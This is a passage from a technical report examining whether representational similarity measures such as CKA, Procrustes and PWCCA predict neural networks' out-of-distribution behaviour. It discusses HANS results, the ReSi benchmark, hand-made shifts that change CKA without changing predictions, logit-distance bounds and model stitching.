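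The models therefore relied on the shortcut to very different degrees, but neither their objective nor their ordinary test accuracy revealed this. Could comparing their feature maps have revealed it?

### Ranking models by distance and by behaviour

Ding and colleagues designed a procedure in 2021 to answer this kind of question for any similarity measure:

1. Collect feature maps that differ in a known way, for example in the seed.
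2. Measure some behaviour $f$ for each, such as accuracy on HANS, and choose the one with the highest value as the reference, $A$.
3. For every other feature map $B$, compute the gap in behaviour, $|f(A)-f(B)|$, and the distance between the two maps, $d(A,B)$. For CKA and PWCCA, the distance is 1 minus the score.
4. Rank the feature maps by gap and by distance, and correlate the two rankings.

The Spearman correlation is 1 if a larger distance always goes with a larger gap, and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Since $A$ has the highest accuracy, the procedure checks whether models further from the best one are also worse. The choice of reference matters because inaccurate models can fail in different ways. Two models might both have 5% accuracy but very different feature maps. If one of them were the reference, correctly measuring a large distance to the other would lower a measure's correlation.

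Even a good measure should score well below 1, because the distance depends on every difference between two feature maps, while $f$ is only one kind of behaviour.

The table gives the Spearman correlations for seven versions of the test. Where the researchers compared several layers separately, the table gives the average correlation over those layers.

| What varies | Behaviour | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
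|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: pretraining seed and layer | Probe accuracy, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: pretraining seed and layer | Probe accuracy, sentiment | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: pretraining seed and deleted directions | Probe accuracy, sentiment | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning seed | HANS, word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Smaller BERT: both seeds | Antonymy test | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
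| Smaller BERT: both seeds | Numerical test | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: training seed | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.06 | not computed |

The high figures in the first two rows are weak evidence of whether separately trained models generalise alike. These tests pool all twelve layers of ten BERT models, and probe accuracy depends much more on the layer than on the seed. A measure can therefore score well just by assigning larger distances to pairs of layers at different depths.

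The third row covers a systematic version of the deletion test from the worked example, where linear CKA was the slowest of the three measures to respond to the damage. Ding and colleagues deleted between 0 and 767 of the 768 directions, in fourteen steps, from each of ten BERT models. Linear CKA again did worst, and the difference was largest in the final layer, where its correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.93 for Procrustes and 0.96 for PWCCA.

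### A partial success on HANS

The HANS row matters most for this report's question because only the seed varies and the behaviour is out-of-distribution accuracy. All three measures had a clear positive correlation with that accuracy. The researchers computed every distance using only ordinary MNLI sentences, so the feature maps for those sentences contained some information about how the models would behave on HANS.

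This is better than the four-image example would suggest. In that example, the colour network and the shape network had identical feature maps on the training images because colour and shape always agreed. Word overlap and implication don't always agree in MNLI, which may be why models that rely on them to different degrees already differ on its sentences.

Ding and colleagues had expected a good measure to give a small distance between models that differ only in their seed, and they faulted PWCCA because changing the seed could affect its distances more than a large difference in depth did. But PWCCA had the highest correlation of the three measures on HANS, so some of the variation it picked up between seeds was relevant to behaviour. Mean CCA did just as well, with an average correlation of 0.58 over the twelve layers, even though it gives every direction the same weight.

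The choice of layer made a large difference, especially for linear CKA:

| Layer of BERT | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.57 |

The three measures perform almost equally at layer 7, but linear CKA is close to useless at layer 12, which feeds the classifier. From layer 8 onwards, PWCCA was significantly better than Procrustes, and Procrustes significantly better than linear CKA, in an analysis of 2,000 random resamples of the models. Linear CKA may do poorly in the last layer because fine-tuning makes the directions that separate the three MNLI answers the strongest ones there. All 100 models separate those answers about equally well, and linear CKA mostly follows the strongest directions. Ding and colleagues did not test this explanation.

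I would not call HANS more than a partial success, though.

A Spearman correlation of 0.57 means the ranking by distance accounts for only about a third of the variation in the ranking by accuracy. The procedure also uses HANS accuracy to choose the reference model, so someone without HANS would not know which of the 100 models to measure distances from. The distance between two arbitrary models might show that they differ, but not which relies more on word overlap.

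### Where the scores failed

Ding and colleagues trained 100 smaller BERT models with eight layers for the antonymy and numerical tests, combining ten pretraining seeds with ten fine-tuning seeds. The antonymy test depends on recognising words with opposite meanings, and the numerical test on reasoning about quantities. Accuracy on both tests varied considerably between models, but it correlated only weakly with distance on the antonymy test and hardly at all on the numerical test. In the last layer, the correlation between linear CKA and the antonymy results was 0.00.

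The image test used 100 ResNet-14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose test accuracy averaged 90.2% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The researchers measured accuracy under 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. For Procrustes, the correlations averaged 0.06 and ranged from −0.23 for altered contrast to 0.17 for one kind of noise.

Ding and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. Out-of-distribution accuracy varied less than it did on HANS, so any correlation with it would be harder to detect. Similarity measures may also work less well when the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds both vary. The second reason cannot explain the image results, since those networks had no separate pretraining. The HANS models may also have been easier to compare because they all started from the same pretrained weights. Networks with different starting weights may differ in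 many ways that don't affect behaviour, and these differences could hide the ones that do.

Sampling error is also a problem when the differences are small. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator when both inputs and neurons are sampled.

A newer measure does better on the two language tests. *From Layers to Networks* combines all the layers of a network before comparing it with another. For each layer, it turns the table $S$ of similarities between $N$ inputs into a table of probabilities,

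$$P=\tfrac{1}{N}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}+\alpha\,HSH,$$

where $H$ subtracts the row and column means and $\alpha$ is small enough to keep every entry from being negative. Each row of $P$ adds up to 1, so it gives the chances of stepping from one input to each of the others in a random walk. Multiplying the tables of all eight layers gives the chances for a walk that takes one step per layer, and a CKA-style formula then compares the resulting tables of two networks.

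The correlation rose to 0.41 on the antonymy test and 0.20 on the numerical test, compared with best averages of 0.24 and 0.12 in the 2021 study. Part of the gain may come from no longer averaging over poor layers, because ordinary linear CKA had already reached 0.26 on the numerical test at layer 6. But nobody could have known in advance to use layer 6, and the combined measure does not require choosing a layer.

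### Seeds in the *ReSi* benchmark

The *ReSi* benchmark (Klabunde et al., ICLR 2025) repeats the seed comparison with many more measures and architectures. Its two seed tests compare all 45 pairs among ten models instead of measuring each model's distance from one reference model, so they do not require knowing which model is best. However, they concern in-distribution accuracy and outputs, and use only the last hidden layer.

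Results over all six tests depend heavily on the kind of data. Linear CKA ranked first of the 24 measures for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. Jaccard similarity was best for images. It finds the nearest neighbours of each input in both feature maps and divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. Measures based on neighbours also did well on graphs. The Procrustes distance was in the better half for all three kinds of data but was best for none.

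Overall ranks can hide how weak the results are on the seed tests. The next table gives rank correlations for the last hidden layer from the fuller results in *From Layers to Networks*. A positive value means that more similar pairs of models tend to have smaller differences in accuracy or class probabilities.

| Networks | Accuracy gap, linear CKA | Accuracy gap, Jaccard | Output difference, linear CKA | Output difference, Jaccard |
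|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, photographs | 0.36 | −0.11 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-34, photographs | −0.07 | −0.13 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-101, photographs | 0.16 | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| VGG-11, photographs | 0.03 | −0.22 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| VGG-19, photographs | −0.20 | 0.07 | −0.06 | 0.33 |
| ViT-B/32, photographs | −0.26 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| ViT-L/32, photographs | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.07 | −0.30 |
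| BERT, film reviews | −0.06 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| ALBERT, film reviews | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| SmolLM2, film reviews | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.24 |

For the seven image networks, the average correlation with the accuracy gap is 0.01 for linear CKA and −0.03 for Jaccard similarity. The result for ResNet-18 alone would have looked much better. Jaccard similarity does somewhat better on outputs, with an average of 0.21 against 0.07. Individual figures are unreliable because each is based on ten models, and every model appears in nine of the 45 pairs.

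The language results give some support to the idea that shared starting weights make models easier to compare. The ALBERT models all started from one pretrained network, and the SmolLM2 models all started from another. Linear CKA was informative about accuracy gaps within each of these groups, but not among the BERT models, which came from different pretraining runs. However, shared starting weights are not enough to make the score reliable. The two kinds of vision transformer (ViT) also started from pretrained weights, and linear CKA had correlations of −0.26 and 0.05 for them. On MNLI, its correlations were about 0.2 for all three language models.

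### Models that differ in more than the seed

Similarity scores agree much better with behaviour when the models are more varied. Bo, Soni and colleagues compared 19 vision models with different architectures and training methods, including some with random weights, in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024). They trained a new linear readout on each model's features for each of 20 datasets. Some datasets kept the ImageNet classes but changed the style of the pictures, while others set new tasks, such as recognising flowers. For every pair of models, they measured how similar the features were and how similar the readouts' predictions and mistakes were, then correlated the two.

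The average correlation was 0.70 for Procrustes, 0.66 for linear CKA and 0.53 for RSA, but only 0.22 for mean CCA. Linear predictivity, which measures how well a regression on one feature map predicts the activations in the other, reached 0.30. Neuroscientists often use it to compare networks with brains.

Procrustes may not do as well on models that differ only in their seed. A model with random weights has very different features from a trained one, and its readout makes very different predictions, so any measure that separates trained from untrained models will get a good correlation. Procrustes separated the two groups clearly, with a $d'$ of 3.73, compared with 0.57 for mean CCA. Here $d'$ is the difference between the average similarity within groups and between groups, divided by the typical spread of the scores. Mean CCA was among the best measures on HANS but the worst in this study,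 so a measure that works for large differences may not be the right one for small ones. Bo and colleagues leave differences in initialisation to future work.

The new readouts also make the task easier for a similarity score, because they remove any differences between the models' own readouts.

In *Measuring the Measures*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) instead judged similarity measures by how well they separate families of models, such as convolutional networks and transformers, or supervised and self-supervised models. Across 35 vision models, RSA did best, with a $d'$ of 3.95, followed by soft matching, which pairs up individual neurons across networks (3.59), Procrustes (3.03) and linear predictivity (2.02). The study did not include CKA.

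Separating model families well does not show that a measure predicts behaviour. In Bo and colleagues' study, convolutional networks and transformers behaved much alike. Even the behavioural measure that separated them best had a $d'$ of only 0.61. A measure very sensitive to architecture may therefore give low scores to models that make nearly the same predictions. Wu and colleagues accept that their standard rests on human intuition about which models belong together, and that models from different families may converge.

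### Predicting failure from one model

The HANS experiment needed a reference model that was already known to generalise well. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, avoid this by measuring the geometry of one model at a time. They treat the features of all images in a class as a cloud of points and look at how easily a linear classifier can separate the clouds. To quantify this, they project the features onto random subspaces and find $N_{\text{crit}}$, the smallest number of dimensions at which the clouds remain separable at least half the time. For $P$ classes,

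$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ measures how many directions the clouds extend in, and the effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ measures how widely they spread relative to their centres. Both give more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes. The utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1 and is low when a network has compressed its classes more than separating them requires. It approaches 0 if each class shrinks to a single point.

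Chou and colleagues trained several architectures on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, weight penalties and optimisers, using three seeds for each setting. All the networks exceeded 99% accuracy on the training images and reached between 88% and 95% on the test images. The researchers then fitted linear probes for classes that the networks had never been trained on. The probes consistently did worse on networks with a low effective dimension and utility on CIFAR-10, while test accuracy predicted how well the probes did only weakly and inconsistently.

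A low dimension predicts worse transfer even though it makes the original classes easier to separate. The nine-loss study found the same trade-off, in which packing each class tightly removed distinctions needed for a new task.

The researchers also tried the method on pretrained ImageNet models for which the PyTorch library offers two sets of weights, the second of which always has higher ImageNet accuracy. When dimension and utility both predicted that the same set would transfer better, the prediction was right in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Choosing the set with higher ImageNet accuracy was right only 37% of the time.

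That contrast makes the method look stronger than it is. The first set of weights usually transferred better, so always choosing it would have been right in 85 of the same 126 comparisons, or 67%. Dimension and utility improved on this rule for only one architecture, a wide ResNet, where they correctly favoured the second set. On the two largest vision transformers, they made only one and four correct predictions out of nine.

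The method also did not work for corrupted images, where the classes stay the same and the network uses its own readout. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor there, but it was unreliable. HANS also keeps the original task and changes only the inputs, so success at predicting transfer to new classes is weak evidence that the same measurements would have identified the BERT models that relied on word overlap.

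## Changing the score without changing the predictions

All the comparisons so far used unmodified trained networks, so a surprising score could have several causes. A more direct test is to change a trained network's features and check whether its predictions change too. Davari and colleagues did this in 2022, in the same paper as their comparison of early layers, and proved that a simple change can bring linear CKA close to 0 while every prediction stays the same.

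### Moving some of the images

Take a centred feature map $X$ and divide its images into two groups. Leave the first group where it is, and add the same vector $cv$ to the row of every image in the second group, where $v$ is a direction of length one and $c$ is a distance. Call the result $Y_c$. As $c$ grows, linear CKA tends to a limit:

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y_c)=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert x\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}},\qquad d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

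$q$ is the share of images that stay in place, and $m$ is the average of their rows. The second factor compares the squared length of $m$ with the average squared length of all the rows. The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of $X$ along its principal directions. The effective dimension $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 25 if it is spread equally over 25 directions.

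Suppose a tenth of the images stay in place, the second factor is 0.2 and the effective dimension is 25. The limit is then $\frac{0.1}{0.9}\times0.2\times5\approx0.11$.

The formula does not depend on the direction $v$. When $c$ is large, the gap between the two groups outweighs everything else in $Y_c$, so its matrix of dot products between images mostly reflects which group each image belongs to. Linear CKA then depends on how much of the structure of $X$ this split accounts for. The product of the first two factors is the share of the variance of $X$ that lies between the groups, about 2% in the example. The limit is higher when the split already accounts for more of that structure. In a fully collapsed layer with ten equally large classes, moving one class far away would reduce CKA to 1/3.

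Whether the predictions change depends on the readout. A linear readout multiplies an image's features by a list of weights $w$ for each class, and after the shift it computes

$$w\cdot(x+cv)=w\cdot x+c\,(w\cdot v).$$

If $v$ is perpendicular to every class's weight vector, the last term is 0 and the outputs do not change, however large $c$ is. Ten classes have only ten weight vectors, so any layer with more than ten neurons has such directions.

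Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures together, and here the measures give different results. The Procrustes distance has the same weakness as CKA. In the example above, its square tends to 1.70 on a scale from 0 to 2. Mean CCA hardly changes, because the shift doesn't change the activations along any direction perpendicular to $v$. In a layer of 64 neurons with no redundant ones, and with more images than neurons, at least 63 of the 64 correlations stay at 1, so their mean can't fall below 0.98.

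The same mechanism can also raise a score. If two networks both place the same group of images far from the rest, the separation between that group and the rest dominates both matrices of dot products, and linear CKA tends to 1 however much the networks differ otherwise.

### One image, or one class

Two special cases of the theorem matter in practice. In the first, only one image moves. Because $X$ is centred, the average of the other $N-1$ rows is very close to 0. If the moved image's row has the average squared length, the first two factors multiply to $1/(N-1)$. With 10,000 images and an effective dimension of 25, the limit is $5/9999$, or about 0.0005. Two feature maps that agree on 9,999 of 10,000 images can therefore have a linear CKA of almost 0.

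In the second case, a flat boundary separates two groups, with $w\cdot x\le k$ for one and $w\cdot x>k$ for the other. If $v$ is perpendicular to $w$, the shift does not change $w\cdot x$ for any point, so the same boundary separates the groups with the same margins (the distances from the boundary to the nearest points). Classical learning theory links large margins to good generalisation, so linear CKA can fall sharply while a property relevant to generalisation stays the same.

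Davari and colleagues first tested this on artificial data. They drew 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube away in a random direction. Linear CKA quickly fell below 0.2, which fits the limit of about 0.11 that the formula gives for these cubes. CKA with an RBF kernel, a nonlinear version that gives more weight to nearby points, also fell below 0.2 at its usual settings. It did not change with a very narrow kernel, but such a kernel captures only very local and possibly trivial relationships.

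They then took the last hidden layer of a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 and moved all the representations of one class in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries between classes. Linear CKA fell towards 0, although one linear classifier could still label both the original and the moved representations with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image also lowered the score drastically, but only when it was moved much further, so one slightly unusual image will not ruin a comparison.

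### Drawing pictures in a heatmap

These shifts were made by hand, and a trained network might not be able to produce them without losing accuracy. Davari and colleagues therefore trained networks to have a particular heatmap, using the loss

$$L=L_{\text{outputs}}+\beta\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh(M_{ij}-T_{ij}).$$

The first term penalises any departure from the original network's outputs. In the second, $M_{ij}$ is the CKA between layers $i$ and $j$ of the network, and $T_{ij}$ is the value the researchers wanted. They lowered the weight $\beta$ whenever accuracy dropped too far and raised it otherwise.

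The table gives accuracies in per cent for linear CKA. The networks had not seen any corrupted images in training.

| Heatmap | Convolutional network | The same, corrupted images | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.9 | 66.0 | 88.7 |
| First and last layers made similar | 85.4 | 65.7 | 88.3 |
| All layers made similar | 85.5 | 66.0 | 88.5 |
| All layers made dissimilar | 85.4 | 65.5 | 85.2 |

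Similarity heatmaps could be made to look like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, or a sword, with model accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. But making all layers dissimilar lowered the transformer's accuracy by 3.5 points, and with one setting of the RBF kernel it lowered the convolutional network's accuracy to 81.7%.

Earlier studies had found bright blocks in the heatmaps of very wide networks and used them to draw conclusions about the effects of width. Davari and colleagues optimised residual networks of two, four and five times the normal width to produce the heatmap of a normal-width network. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at twice the normal width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. A wide network can therefore perform well without the blocks. The new heatmaps still resembled the normal network's when computed on scans of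 lymph-node tissue, although the optimisation had used only CIFAR-10.

To find out how the optimisation had done this, they plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar. Some of the images from a single class had moved far away from all the others. The theorem describes this kind of change, although nothing in the loss specifically rewarded it.

A researcher can thus change CKA almost freely with little loss of accuracy, on both ordinary and corrupted images. But networks can be equally accurate without making the same predictions. The two networks here, with accuracies of 85.9% and 85.4%, could disagree on anywhere from 0.5% to 28.7% of images, and the paper does not report how often they do. The heatmaps also show CKA between layers of a single network, whereas the usual argument about generalisation is based on CKA between two networks.

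The manipulations are weak evidence about ordinary training, because the loss explicitly rewarded a particular CKA value. Davari and colleagues write that they do not intend to cast doubt on linear CKA in general, and that some of the harmful changes may not occur in many applications. They advise the most caution when nobody knows how a model was produced, as with many downloaded pretrained models.

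High scores can also be produced this way. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted synthetic data until they scored highly against recordings of brain activity, then tested whether a decoder could read the variables of the animal's or person's task from the synthetic data, as it could from the recordings. A CKA near 1 did not guarantee that it could, and neither did a high score from linear regression, even with regularisation and cross-validation. This is closer to the usual mistake, which is to take a high score as evidence that the two sets of data contain the same information.

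Braun and colleagues prove that a two-layer linear network can generalise well, or be robust to input noise, without its representations reflecting its task. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) studies the same question in nonlinear networks, where the same function can have an even wider range of representations.

### Extreme activations in ordinary networks

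Language models develop extreme activations that they weren't explicitly trained to produce. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction accounts for 96.66% of the variance in GPT-2's activations. The first token (a word or part of one) of each text causes nearly all of this. Without it, the largest direction accounts for only 3.89%. In Pythia-160M, a similarly small model, leaving out the first token only lowers the share from 92.41% to 88.16%, so this is not a general remedy.

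Such directions are more likely to hide differences between two models than to create false ones. Suppose two models each have 96.66% of their variance in one direction, and this direction separates the first token from the rest in the same way in both. Their linear CKA is then above 0.998, even if the rest of their features are unrelated. The four-image example shows the same effect with a much smaller imbalance.

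Some researchers now correct for the influence of a few dominant dimensions on the score. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five highest-variance dimensions before computing CKA, citing Davari and colleagues. *LastOPD* (2026) computes its heatmap with and without the 1% of channels that have the largest activations. In each of its five language models, the largest channel is 32 to 83 times the median. If the score changes greatly after such a correction, the original score mostly reflected a few channels. A stable score is more trustworthy, although the removed channels may matter to the readout.

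### Do similar outputs require similar features?

Davari and colleagues changed the features while keeping the outputs fixed or nearly fixed. A related question is whether two separately trained models with nearly the same outputs must have similar features. Even if they must, this would not justify inferring the converse, that models with similar features behave similarly.

In 2025, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied models that compute the probability of a label $y$ for an input $x$ as

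$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the row for input $x$ in the feature map of the last hidden layer, and $g(y)$ is the readout's weights for label $y$. Many image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next tokens.

If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, earlier work had shown that their features differ only by an invertible linear map. The reason is that

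$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)=f(x)\cdot\bigl(g(y)-g(y_0)\bigr)$$

for any two labels $y$ and $y_0$. With $D$ features, choosing $D$ different labels for $y$ gives $D$ linear equations, and solving them for both models yields $f(x)=Af'(x)$ with the same matrix $A$ for every input. Mean CCA is then 1. This requires the features and the differences between the weights to span all $D$ dimensions, so there must be more labels than features. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer features, but a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 512 features and only ten labels.

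In practice, no two separately trained models give exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of how close they are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,p')=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over inputs. Nielsen and colleagues prove that even an arbitrarily small KL divergence does not guarantee similar features.

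Their proof constructs two models. In a version with two features, the class weights point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, and the features of each image lie near the weights of its class. The second model has the same layout with the classes in a different order. The two models choose the same class for every image. Lengthening the weights raises the probability both models give to that class, so the KL divergence between their predictions shrinks towards 0. The features stay the same, and for a suitable order no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. When the researchers increased the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 and mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

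The KL divergence does not capture the difference because it weights each label by its probability. If both models assign nearly all the probability for a picture to "cat", the KL divergence barely changes with whether "dog" or "lorry" ranks second. But that ranking depends on which classes are neighbours in the feature map.

Nielsen and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, each with only two features and a different random seed. In the feature space, cars were next to lorries and cats next to dogs in every network, but aeroplanes were next to birds in only five. In four others, frogs were between them. One pair of networks had nearly equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of only 0.55.

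This shows that equally good networks can arrange their classes differently, but it isn't an example of the theorem. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, more than in the constructed pair with the shortest weights, so their outputs were not close. The limit of two features may also have restricted the arrangement in ways that would not apply to a normal network, since each class on a circle can have only two neighbours. The paper notes that training will not necessarily find such a construction, even though one exists.

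The paper also defines a distance between outputs that, when small, guarantees similar features. For each label, it rescales the two models' log-probabilities and measures how much their difference varies over the inputs. It does the same for each input over the labels, and takes the largest value. The log-probabilities are not weighted by probability, so unlikely labels count as much as likely ones. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity between the models' features is at most $2D\varepsilon$, where $D$ is the number of features and a dissimilarity of 0 means the features are equivalent. With two features, this bound is informative only when $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25, but the distance for the CIFAR-10 pair was about 1.55.

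In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar features, and their outputs were also closer by this distance. This is consistent with what Morcos and colleagues found in 2018 when they varied width.

### A bound from the logits

A simpler distance gives a more usable guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the two models' lists of logits, $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$, after subtracting each list's mean:

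$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\lVert u(x)-u'(x)\rVert^2,\qquad \text{mean CCA}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{D\,\mu_D}$$

For models with $D$ features, the first model's logits vary along at most $D$ directions, and $\mu_D$ is the variance along the weakest of them. With ten features, $\mu_D=4$ and a squared logit distance of 8, mean CCA must be at least 0.8. If the logits hardly vary along the weakest direction, the bound becomes useless, because mean CCA weights all directions equally.

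The KL divergence can stand in for the logit distance only if no label's probability ever falls below some value $\tau$, with $\tau$ under 1/3. In that case

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

For $\tau=0.001$, the factor multiplying the KL divergence is about 190,000, so even a KL divergence of 0.0001 allows a squared logit distance of about 19. Since the probabilities of the $K$ labels add up to 1, $\tau$ can't exceed $1/K$, and in practice it is usually much smaller.

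For these models and this layer, the logit bound also implies that the logits must differ if mean CCA is low, though the difference may affect only unlikely labels and never change a prediction. A high mean CCA does not imply that the probabilities match. The 2026 paper describes two models with different probabilities whose mean CCA is 1 for both the features and the readout weights. It also defines a dissimilarity that is 0 exactly when the probabilities are equal, but computing it requires the readouts as well as the feature maps.

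*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* proves that feature similarity can imply functional similarity, but its theorem requires much more than a high CKA and covers only newly trained predictors.

The 2026 paper tested its bound by distillation, training student networks to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Some students minimised the KL divergence and others the squared logit distance. On SUB, a set of generated bird pictures, the researchers also fitted linear probes for attributes the teacher had learned along with the species, such as crest colour.

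| Dataset and network | Label accuracy (%) | Attribute accuracy (%) | Mean CCA with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, teacher | 54.0 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, KL student | 48.0 | – | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100, logit student | 49.3 | – | 0.76 |
| SUB, teacher | 91 | 92 | – |
| SUB, KL student | 93 | 6 | 0.42 |
| SUB, logit student | 92 | 72 | 0.99 |

The KL student on SUB was slightly better than its teacher at naming the bird, but a probe for the attributes barely beat the 3% expected from guessing. The low mean CCA reflected this weakness, while label accuracy did not. The similarity score was therefore informative about frozen transfer here, unlike for many of the pretrained vision models.

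The experiment does not isolate the effect that the theorem describes, because on SUB the logit students also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the KL students did. The networks had only ten features on SUB and 50 on CIFAR-100, which kept the number of features below the number of labels. Language models usually have fewer features than labels without this restriction, but Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried the method on them. They also point out that if the teacher's ranking of unlikely labels is mostly noise, a student trained to match logits will learn the noise as well.

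## Networks that rely on colour joined to networks that rely on shape

Representational scores ignore the readout, so they can change a great deal while a network's predictions stay the same. Stitching uses the readout directly, by having the late layers of one network classify images from another network's features. Experiments with coloured digits show that the late layers can do this as accurately as with their own features even when the two networks extract different information from an image.

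### How to join two networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned it into a general method for comparing networks. A stitch $s$ connects the sender's frozen layers up to layer $\ell$, written $S_{\le\ell}$, to the receiver's frozen layers after it, $R_{>\ell}$. Training adjusts only $s$, so that the joined network classifies the training images correctly. The stitching penalty is the extra error on test images compared with the intact receiver:

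$$\text{penalty}=\mathrm{err}(R_{>\ell}\circ s\circ S_{\le\ell})-\mathrm{err}(R)$$

In convolutional networks, $s$ is a 1×1 convolution, which makes each new channel a weighted sum of the old channels plus a constant, using the same weights at every position in the image. For 64 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, it has 4,160 parameters, whereas an unrestricted linear map between the 4,096 activations would have almost 17 million. The restriction matters because a powerful stitch could learn the task by itself. To check whether theirs did, Bansal and colleagues stitched untrained senders into trained receivers and found a high penalty, especially at later layers.

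Bansal and colleagues argue that stitching has several advantages over CKA. Adding 1,000 random features to a layer lowers CKA, but a stitch can give those features zero weight. The stitching penalty is in familiar units, such as percentage points of accuracy. Stitching can also show that one network's layers are better than another's, while CKA can only show that they differ. When the researchers put the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images into one trained on 10,000, the second network improved.

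Stitching also showed that a supervised network can use features learned without labels, which Grigg and colleagues' CKA scores could not establish. Between a SimCLR network and a supervised network trained on CIFAR-10, CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, layers from networks trained with SimCLR and two other self-supervised methods could replace the early layers of a supervised ResNet-50 with only a small penalty.

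Randomising all the training labels had a larger effect. Bansal and colleagues found that the first half of a network trained this way worked less well than that of a normally trained network when joined to the second half of another network. When they randomised only 10% or 50% of the labels, the first half worked as well as a normally trained one.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a stitch just before the receiver's final layer is only a linear probe on the sender. The final layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. With a linear stitch $M$, an image with sender features $x$ gets the logits

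$$W(Mx+b)+c=(WM)x+\text{constant}.$$

If the receiver has at least as many features as classes, and no class's weights are a linear combination of the others', a suitable $M$ can make $WM$ any matrix. Training the stitch is then equivalent to training a new linear classifier on the sender's features, and the receiver contributes nothing. Linear probes are known to do well on SimCLR features, so we should expect a small penalty at this position. Earlier positions provide a better test, because the receiver's nonlinear layers still have to process the stitched features.

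### Late layers that fit early ones

Bansal and colleagues joined layers at the same depth. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, also joined layers at different depths. They trained 16 small residual networks on CIFAR-10, each with 10 to 18 layers, and stitched every block of each network into every block of every other.

They expected each layer to fit only one or two layers at a similar depth. Instead, a sender's layer could replace almost any receiver layer at the same or an earlier relative depth, and the joined network still reached about 90% accuracy. Stitching an early layer into a much later position did not work.

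Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. Late layers might retain nearly all the detail that early layers need, or the stitch might produce features that the receiver classifies correctly even though they are unlike any it normally processes. They called the second explanation the hacking hypothesis and tested it by measuring how far the stitched features were from the receiver's own. The distances were usually larger than those for a stitch trained to reproduce the receiver's features, but not by enough to confirm the hypothesis. They still recommended stitching as a basis for better measures.

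### Coloured digits

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested stitching on networks whose features they could control. They made several versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by adding coloured backgrounds. Each colour varied slightly from image to image so that a network could not memorise exact pixel values.

| Training data | Image | Label | Useful feature |
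|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated | digit on the colour that always goes with it | digit, and so also colour | either |
| Digit | digit on a random colour | digit | shape |
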